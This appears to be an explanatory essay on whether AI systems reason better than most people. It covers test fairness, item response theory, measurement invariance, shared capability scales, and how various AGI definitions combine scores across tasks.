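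Contamination doesn't always have a detectable effect. *QEDBENCH* (2026) contains 272 problems that ask for university-level proofs, with a passing score of 0.9. Five models scored an average of 0.017 higher on problems whose solutions were online, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that none of the methods for detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

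An error of 10 or 20 percentage points on the AIME would not change the conclusion that the best models beat most people, because few adults can solve even one of its problems. Errors matter more on famous puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem, where a model may have memorized the answer, so new versions of those puzzles are much better evidence.

### Equal conditions or best conditions

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems equal conditions. If one side then wins, nobody can attribute the result to better tools. But equal conditions can still favour one side, as they do when neither gets examples. Giving both sides a Python interpreter is also little use to people who can't program.

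The alternative is to test each side at its best, with the tools it normally uses. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that tests should resemble the way people use models, and warns that poor settings can make a model look less capable than it is. This is hard to do in practice. For example, MathArena does not let models search the web when they answer its research questions, because the answers come from public papers. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions, but a mathematician at work could look things up.

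A common objection to testing people and AI each at their best is that a calculator helps a person get more sums right without making them more intelligent. By the same logic, a model that scores higher with Python has not become better at reasoning. Burnell and colleagues accept this but point out that the human brain is also made of connected parts.

Comparing a harness to the brain is only partly convincing, because people take the same brain to every test, whereas developers can build a different harness for each benchmark. It is more reasonable to count a harness as part of the system if it stays the same across many tasks. Even then, the harness can change a score a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

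Whether a fair comparison should allow tools depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether AI reasons better than most people, researchers should give each side clear instructions and a suitable format, but no tool that does the reasoning for it. To find out which would get more answers right in ordinary use, they should let both use whatever tools they normally would. Many people's usual tools now include an AI system, so the second test would partly compare AI with itself.

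## Can people and AI systems be placed on one scale of ability?

Even a fair test measures performance only on its own questions. If a person scores 70% on a school exam and an AI system scores 40% on olympiad problems, the scores don't show which is better at mathematics. Psychologists have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and they solve it by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. AI researchers have borrowed this method to compare models, and some have tried to add people to the same scale. A shared scale works only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for AI.

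### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of formulas for the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly. A common one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 1/2, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. (The OECD's survey of adults uses a 67% chance instead.) The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the item separates test-takers with ability above *b* from those below it.

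For example, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) tested exam questions on students and found that those written by AI had an average discrimination of 1.3. On a question with that discrimination, a student whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 79% chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit below has a 21% chance. If the discrimination were 0.3, the chances would be 57% and 43%, and the answer would reveal little about either student's ability.

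Nobody can observe θ or *b* directly, so software estimates them by searching for the values that make the test-takers' answers most probable. It can also link two tests that share some items. Suppose two schools use different exams with one question in common, which has a discrimination of 1. If pupils at one school have a 50% chance of solving it and pupils at the other have a 73% chance, the second group's ability is one unit higher. This difference can then be used to place the other questions from both exams on the same scale.

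Test-makers often set the scale so that abilities in the reference population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If abilities are normally distributed, someone with an ability (θ) of 1 is better than 84% of that population. An AI system with a trustworthy θ on this scale would have a percentile too, even if it had never taken the same test as most of those people.

### The same total from opposite answers

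Suppose a test has six items with equal discrimination. Three are puzzles about everyday situations and three are long algebra problems. If a person solves only the puzzles and a model solves only the algebra problems, both score three out of six.

If the test-makers estimate difficulty from a group in which half the members are like this person and half are like this model, half the group will solve each item, so all six items will seem equally difficult. The person and the model will get the same θ, which predicts a 50% chance of solving each item. This is wrong for both, because each is nearly certain to solve three of the items and has almost no chance of solving the other three.

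Estimating difficulty from people alone corrects the description of the person but not of the model. Suppose that, for people, the puzzles have a difficulty of −2 and the algebra problems a difficulty of 2, and that the discrimination *a* is 1 for all six. Because discrimination is equal, the estimate of θ depends only on the number of correct answers, so the person and the model both get θ = 0. The predicted chance of a correct answer is then 88% on each puzzle and 12% on each algebra problem. The person's exact pattern of answers has a probability of 0.88⁶, or about 47%, while the model's has a probability of 0.12⁶, or about 3 in a million.

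θ = 0 describes the model badly, which is obvious from the individual answers but not from the totals alone.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(X | ξ = *y*).

X is the answers, ξ (xi) is the true ability and *g* is the group. Among test-takers with the same ability, the distribution of answers must not depend on their group. In item response theory, this means that every item has the same *a* and *b* in both groups.

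An item that breaks the condition shows differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines this as a difference between groups in the chance that equally able people answer correctly. For instance, a probability question about poker may be easier for pupils who play cards than for equally able pupils who don't.

Sühr and colleagues argue that we cannot use human tests to assess human-like abilities in AI unless someone has shown that the tests are invariant, meaning that they measure the same ability in the same way in both people and AI. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. Test-makers choose and calibrate their items using a particular group of people, so the calibration may not hold for a language model. The ability may also be organised differently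 in a model, or may not exist there.

Their clearest example comes from personality tests, where people rate statements from 1 to 5 and some are scored in reverse. Agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion, while agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones. If half the statements are reversed, its average is 3. Human averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks like a typical person even though its answers have nothing to do with the statements.

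Reasoning tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because nobody can get most of the answers right by repeating one option. Sühr and colleagues checked for invariance in personality tests, so their result doesn't show that mathematics or logic tests lack it. Invariance between people and AI on these tests is unproven. Proving it would be hard, since the usual methods compare two large samples and it isn't clear what a representative sample of AI models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

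We can count how many adults an AI system outscores on the same items without assuming invariance. But we need that assumption to say that the system has more reasoning ability than those adults, or to predict that it will also outscore them on a different test. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they point out that rankings carry over reliably from one test to another only among models with the same training data, which people and AI systems do not share.

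Invariance can fail even when all the test-takers are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same items in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items differed significantly in difficulty in the other language, after an adjustment for overall differences. On MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, 32% did. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points. Poor translations may explain some of this. But if changing the language can alter an item's difficulty this much for models, changing from people to models probably alters the difficulty of some items too.

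### Are the same items hard for people and AI?

The most detailed study of this question is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023, on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and editing or rearranging text.

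The researchers gave each item a difficulty from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage of people who would be expected to fail it. For most tasks they calculated this from a simple feature, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used a survey to match the feature to people's expectations. Turning "efe" into a word has a difficulty of 18, "ngiotuq" has 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" has 97. (The answers are "fee", "quoting" and "acknowledgements".)

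Every model became less accurate as items became harder for people, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. This is good evidence that many of the same things are difficult for both people and AI, although difficulty was measured largely by how hard people expected items to be, rather than by how many people failed them.

But the models also failed items that people find easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items, after allowing for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on most of the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more may get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right.

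These failures can occur even when the correlation is strong. Suppose a model gets 85% of easy items right, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. Its accuracy falls steadily with difficulty, yet it fails about one easy item in seven. Under the formula for P, a test-taker who can solve hard items will almost never fail very easy ones, because P approaches 1 as *b* falls. A model that fails 15% of even the easiest items does not fit that curve.

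These models are old, and the best systems of late 2026 probably make far fewer such errors. More recent studies still find only a partial match between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) used competition mathematics problems that the website Art of Problem Solving had rated for difficulty. The rank correlation between these ratings and the models' average accuracy was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as rated difficulty rose.

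*RIDE* also used item response theory to estimate each problem's difficulty from the answers of 35 models. These estimates agreed less well with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.34. Kendall's rank correlation, another measure, was 0.25. Ignoring ties, this means the estimates and the ratings agreed on which of two randomly chosen problems was harder 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

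The agreement would probably be better on a test that ran from simple sums to olympiad problems, because competition problems vary less in difficulty. The ratings are also people's judgements rather than the share of contestants who solved each problem.

Some test developers hope to try out new items on language models instead of students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that models can reproduce much of the human order of item difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Ten models systematically underestimated difficulty on 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil. The simulated students also differed too little from one another. This is a problem particularly for easy items, because if every simulated student gets two items right, developers can't tell from those answers which is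 harder for real students.

### The "Rosetta Stone" scale

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have applied the idea behind item response theory to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. It is the same curve as before, with a benchmark in place of an item and a percentage score in place of a chance of success. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

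Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model was tested on every benchmark, but the benchmarks that models have in common make it possible to place them all on one scale. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

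The scale predicts some results that were not used to build it. One is a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark with enough data.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark with images, where Google's Gemini models did better. The method also uses average scores rather than answers to individual items. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even if the models' answers stayed the same. Averages can also hide opposite patterns of success, as in the six-item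 example.

### Adding people to the scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the Rosetta Stone scale by treating groups of them as if they were models. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them into groups and estimated a capability for each:

| Group | Capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
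| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not yet |

The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, which scored 2.81 on this version of the scale, so "not yet" does not cover the models of late 2026. The Lab extended the trend and forecast that models would reach the level of the top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

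This order appeared only after the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. Those eight were mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

The reason is that the groups had taken different tests. Ordinary people had scores such as 84% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and 100% on a test of visual physics. These benchmarks count as difficult on the scale because AI models did badly on them, so doing well on them greatly raises people's estimated capability. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests and had no scores on the tests that are easy for people. When the Lab guessed some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human's estimated capability still seemed too high.

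Better data might correct the order of the human groups, but people and AI models would still find different things difficult. As the Lab points out, a person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, while AI models often do the first and fail the second. Removing the benchmarks on which people and AI disagree about difficulty makes a single scale possible by leaving out the evidence against it. This is reasonable if the scale is only for technical and scientific tests, and the Lab limits its claims to these.

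The data are also limited, with only two to four scores for most groups. The average human's place on the technical scale depends on a science test for school pupils, a trivia quiz and MMLU, none of which is mainly a test of logic or mathematics. The top performers' capability of 4.53 comes from two scores of 90%, one by the best player on an image benchmark and one by the three-time Olympiad gold medallist who solved 18 of 20 problems from MATH. Those 20 problems were of mixed difficulty, but the Lab entered the score under MATH's hardest level.

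The "average human" here is also a set of average scores, mainly from online workers. The scale doesn't measure how much individuals vary around that average, so a model at 1.60 is above the average human's 0.55 but could be better than 60% of people or 99%.

### Levels of demand

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") replaces the single scale with 18, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions for rating how much of each ability a test item demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or above. In one of the paper's examples, the solver is told how five groups, A to E, overlap (every A is a B, for instance, and no C is a D) and has to work out what follows about A and E. This puzzle might be rated 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding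 other people's minds.

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from the answers of whoever took the test, so the estimate can change when a new group of models takes it. ADeLe instead bases an item's levels on its content, and used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

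To measure a system's ability on one scale, the researchers take the items that place no higher demand on any other scale, plot the system's success rate at each level and find the level where it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

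Separate scales deal with part of the problem in the six-item example. The person could score high on everyday knowledge and low on quantitative reasoning, and the model could do the reverse. But separate scales do not help if a model sometimes fails easy items for no apparent reason.

The levels alone also don't show how a system compares with people. Half of all adults might reach level 3 in logical reasoning, or only one in a thousand might. Level 3 in reasoning may also be more or less common than level 3 in knowledge.

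### From levels to the world population

Romero and colleagues try to fix this by linking each level to the share of the world's population that could solve items at that level. If *p* is the share of people who would solve an item, its level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*).

The base, *B*, is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls from one level to the next. ADeLe's original rule of thumb was a base of 10, so one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 100,000 at level 5.

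An item that 2% of people would solve has a level of −log₁₀(0.02), or 1.7, in base 10. Romero and colleagues estimate that the right base is about 5.1 for knowledge, which puts the item at level 2.4, and 1.74 for quantitative reasoning, which would put it at level 7.1.

The paper also uses a version of the formula with an extra √*B*:

*L* = log_*B*(√*B*/*p*).

This adds exactly half a level whatever the base. With base 10, it gives level 1 to an item that 32% of people solve, which is the middle of the range from 10% to 100% on a logarithmic scale. The results for the same item are:

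| Scale | Base | *L* = −log_*B*(*p*) | Version with √*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule of thumb | 10 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

Anyone comparing two levels therefore has to know which base and which version of the formula they come from.

How rare a level is among people depends heavily on the base. In quantitative reasoning, level 5 means one person in 100,000 with the original base of 10, but about one in 16 with the new base of 1.74. An AI system at that level could therefore look like a rare genius or a good student, depending on the base.

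Even the new figure is doubtful. Romero and colleagues found each base by plotting the estimated difficulty of items against their ADeLe levels and fitting a straight line. The base depends only on the line's slope, but the line for quantitative reasoning also starts well above zero. If we use the whole line, about 2% of people would solve a typical level 5 item. The base alone implies that 6% would, and it puts an item that 2% of people solve at level 7.1.

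### Can language models estimate how everyone would do?

Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the results. They started with items that large groups of people had already answered. One, from PISA, says that a man's steps per minute, *n*, and the length of his pace in metres, *P*, are related by *n*/*P* = 140. Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, and students have to calculate his walking speed. (He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour.)

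In the PISA sample, 19% of students answered this question correctly. The researchers gave the models the question, this figure and a description of the students. They asked the models to estimate the chance that a person chosen at random from the world population would answer the question correctly, allowing for factors such as education, age and forgetting. That population includes babies and people with dementia, so it is an easier group to outperform than adults alone.

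To check the method, the researchers gave five models the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which was already known. They did this with three sets of items. These came from PISA, from ICAR, a free collection of reasoning questions, and from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 9 to 14. For ICAR and TIMSS, the paper also reports how close the subgroup's rate was to the whole sample's with no adjustment at all:

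| Items | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 0.09 to 0.11 | – | 0.76 to 0.83 | – |
| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 means 3 percentage points. On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error, which is a real success. On TIMSS, three of the five made the error larger and two made it very slightly smaller. All five correlated less well with the truth than the unadjusted rates did, so it would have been better to leave the subgroup's figures alone. (The unadjusted figures are averages over groups, and the models' figures seem to combine all the groups, so the comparison is not exact.)

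Romero and colleagues conclude that the method has low error and preserves the order of difficulty, which is true of ICAR but not of TIMSS. They attribute the weaker TIMSS results to its more varied content and participating countries. But the world's population is even more varied, so TIMSS is probably the better guide to how well the method would work for the whole world.

The researchers divided the countries into two groups by how well the models had done. The correlation was about 0.59 in the group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02, or almost no relationship, in the group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The paper presents this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. Grouping countries by the models' performance was bound to produce a better group and a worse one, but the membership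 of the groups does suggest a cultural pattern. If the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent everyone, because most people don't live in English-speaking countries.

The check was also easier than the real task. Each subgroup was part of the whole sample, so a large subgroup's success rate could not be far from the overall rate. For example, about two thirds of the original ICAR sample were women. The mean age in that sample was 26, most members were students, and about three quarters lived in the United States. Extrapolating from this sample to the whole world is a much bigger step, and there are no true figures to check the result against.

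The language models gave different estimates at that step. On ICAR items, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' actual success rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's differed by 34, so the two models' estimates must have differed from each other by about 17 points or more on average. With base 1.74, a quantitative item is at level 1.7 if a model estimates that 40% of people would solve it and at level 2.7 if the estimate is 23%, so the choice of language model alone can move an item by a whole level.

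Other evidence also suggests that language models are bad at predicting what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models predicted how difficult the items in a large reading and writing test were for the people who took it. GPT-4.1's predictions were the best, with an agreement of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty. Romero and colleagues' models had an easier task because they had data on how one group of people had done, but more capable models may not be better at it.

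Even a perfect estimate of *p* would not give an AI system's percentile. Suppose that everyone in the world has the same ability and a 2% chance of solving an item. On any given day 2% of people will solve it, but they are no better than the rest. A system with a 50% chance of solving it has more ability than everyone, not just more than 98% of people. In reality people's abilities differ and luck plays a smaller part, so the system's percentile depends on how much ability varies and how much luck affects the results.

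To turn a level into a percentile, researchers would need to know how ability is distributed among people, which requires many people's answers to many items. If they had those answers from a representative sample, they could simply give the AI system the same items and count how many people it outscored.

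## How can many kinds of task be combined into one measure of broad reasoning ability?

Suppose that an AI system scores at the 99th percentile of adults on equations, the 99th on deduction, the 90th on number patterns and the 20th on visual puzzles. It is better than most people at three kinds of task and worse than most at the fourth. Whether it is better "overall" depends on how one combines the four numbers:

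| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the tasks on which it beats most people | 3 out of 4 |
| Arithmetic mean (add the numbers and divide by four) | 77 |
| Geometric mean (multiply them and take the fourth root) | 65 |
| Harmonic mean (divide four by the sum of 1/99, 1/99, 1/90 and 1/20) | 49 |
| Minimum | 20 |

The rules differ in how much a strength can make up for a weakness. In the arithmetic mean, a point gained on number patterns counts as much as a point gained on visual puzzles. The minimum counts only the lowest score, which here is the one for visual puzzles.

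The mean can also give the tasks different weights. If visual puzzles get a weight of *w* and the other three tasks, which average 96, share the rest equally, the mean is 96(1 − *w*) + 20*w*. This falls below 50 only when *w* is more than about 61%. Few people would give visual puzzles that much weight in a measure of reasoning, so for this system the choice between the mean and the minimum matters more than the exact weights.

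A mean percentile of 77 is different from being ahead of 77% of people overall. To estimate the system's overall rank, we can convert each score to standard deviations above or below the human mean and average those instead. The system's average is 1.27. If people's scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two tasks, their averages have a standard deviation of only 0.79, because someone who excels at one task is often ordinary at another. The system is then 1.27/0.79 = 1.61 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 95% of people.

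Comparing the system with a person requires no weights if one of them scores higher on all four tasks. The system outscores at most 20% of people on all four, since the other 80% beat it on visual puzzles, and at most 1% of people beat it on all four. The remaining people, at least 79%, beat the system on some tasks and lose to it on others, so whether it is better than they are depends on the rule for combining the tasks.

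Researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence, or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), that apply to both machines and people. Each contains a rule for combining tasks, though it is not always presented as one.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. They collected experts' definitions and concluded that most describe, in essence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. They chose rewards over instructions because a machine, like an animal that researchers reward with food, may not understand language.

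Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the environments cannot all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Simpler environments therefore get more weight.

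Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program and about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit program. An agent that earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two gets a higher total than an agent that does the reverse.

The main objection to the measure, made in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), is that it gives very high weight to the simplest problems. Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, which partly offsets this, but any single olympiad problem would still count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. That is a sensible preference for an agent to have, but it doesn't follow that simple problems are the most important ones.

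The measure also can't be applied exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. K also depends on the programming language. If an environment takes 20 bits in one language and 30 in another, switching from the first to the second divides its weight by 1,024. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses using the simplest possible computer as the standard, but someone still has to choose that standard, and the choice affects the weights.

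Legg and Hutter avoided percentiles. An IQ score compares a person with a group, and they thought such a comparison would work badly for machines, whose abilities might differ enormously and would keep changing as technology improved. Their measure therefore can't show whether an AI system beats most people unless many people are tested in the same environments.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

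François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, thinks that adding up benchmark scores measures the wrong thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can give a system skill with enough training data even if it has no general ability to reason.

Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but under Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, the first player would rate much higher. Roughly, he divides the difficulty of the new situations a system learns to handle by the sum of the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. He then averages the result over a range of tasks, so his definition also requires a choice of tasks and weights.

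It is very hard to measure what a person or a model started with. An adult approaches a new puzzle with decades of experience and whatever evolution built into the brain, while a language model relies on training data that developers rarely disclose in full. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem by counting only actions within each game. A person who masters a game in 200 moves looks very efficient by this measure, but the comparison with a model could change if it included the person's childhood experience and the model's training.

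The definition also gives little weight to what a system can already do. A model that can solve almost any equation without further learning is very useful to someone who needs one solved, however much data its developers used. An AI system could reason better than most people but learn less efficiently than they do, or the reverse.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores tended to rise and fall together. The theory has three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and general intelligence at the top.

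One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and made ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each is worth 10 points out of 100:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
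| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the points GPT-5 lost were for memory, vision and speed, so its total is a poor guide to its ability in logic and mathematics. The parts relevant to logic and mathematics are mathematics (10 points), deduction (2) and induction (4). GPT-5 got 14 of these 16 points, or 88%, and GPT-4 got 4, or 25%. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and the best systems of late 2026 would presumably do better.

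A score of 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it beats 57% of people. One sample question asks for the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kx*e^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equal to 1 (the answer is 4). Most adults couldn't answer this, so the typical adult would score below 100%, but the total doesn't show how far below. Burnell and colleagues include this definition among earlier efforts that they think lack robust comparisons with human performance.

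The weights are open to dispute as well. Taking the abilities from an established theory stops people who write a definition from choosing a list to suit the verdict they want. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with this, but points out that the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the rule for the total are still matters of judgement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but produces a very different measure. Half of its generality score comes from an average of four kinds of thinking and the other half from sensing and movement, so a program that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50%.

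Dividing the abilities differently also changes the total. The list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had counted them as one and given GPT-5 a score of 2 out of 10 for it, the model's average over the resulting nine abilities would have been 61% instead of 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend publishing the score for each ability because the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored zero on storing memories and full marks on everything else would get 90% overall, even though it couldn't remember one day's work the next day.

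### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that the arithmetic mean is the wrong rule, because it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* goes towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lower values of *p* punish weaknesses more. Fourati's own measure averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. (He puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point above the total in the table.)

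GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati gets 16% because he replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used one hundredth instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth, so the geometric mean and the overall score of 24% depend heavily on an arbitrary number.

Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and another model reached 95% on that benchmark within about a year.

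His general point is better than his numbers. Weaknesses matter most when a job needs every ability at once. Someone who works on a project for months has to remember what they did last week, and skill at algebra won't make up for forgetting it. But a person with poor eyesight can still be an excellent mathematician, and a company can give an AI system the equations and leave the visual puzzles to people. An average is therefore reasonable if the user can choose which tasks to hand over, and otherwise something closer to the lowest score is reasonable.

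The disagreement is also limited to how to measure the progress of systems that fall short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks on all ten abilities. A system with full marks would score 100% whether its results were combined using the arithmetic mean, Fourati's averages or the minimum.

### Above the median on everything

Google DeepMind has proposed two other rules. Its 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework rates systems on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. At the "competent" level, a system is at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. The invented system would reach the "expert" level despite its weak result on visual puzzles if its percentiles referred to skilled adults and three tasks out of four counted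 as "most".

In DeepMind's newer framework, published in 2026, Burnell and colleagues give a system a percentile for each of ten faculties but no overall score. Shane Legg, one of those colleagues, had proposed the single number for universal intelligence 19 years earlier. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. One of their tests requires a system to be above the human median on all ten, which makes it a minimum rule. The invented system would fail it if visual puzzles were one of the faculties.

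Most people would fail it too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the chance of being above the median on all of them would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But people who do well on one tend to do well on others. Suppose a person's score on each faculty is the sum of a general part, shared by all ten, and a specific part, independent for each. If all these parts are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on all ten only if the general part is larger than the largest of the ten specific shortfalls. The general part and the ten shortfalls are 11 independent numbers from the same distribution, so the chance that the general part is the largest is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

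Under these assumptions, only about 9% of people are above the median on all ten faculties. By the same argument, only about 9% are below the median on all ten, so the other 91% would outperform a system just above the median on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching the abilities of at least half of the human sample. That is right for each faculty separately, but wrong if it means that half of people are no better than the system at any of them.

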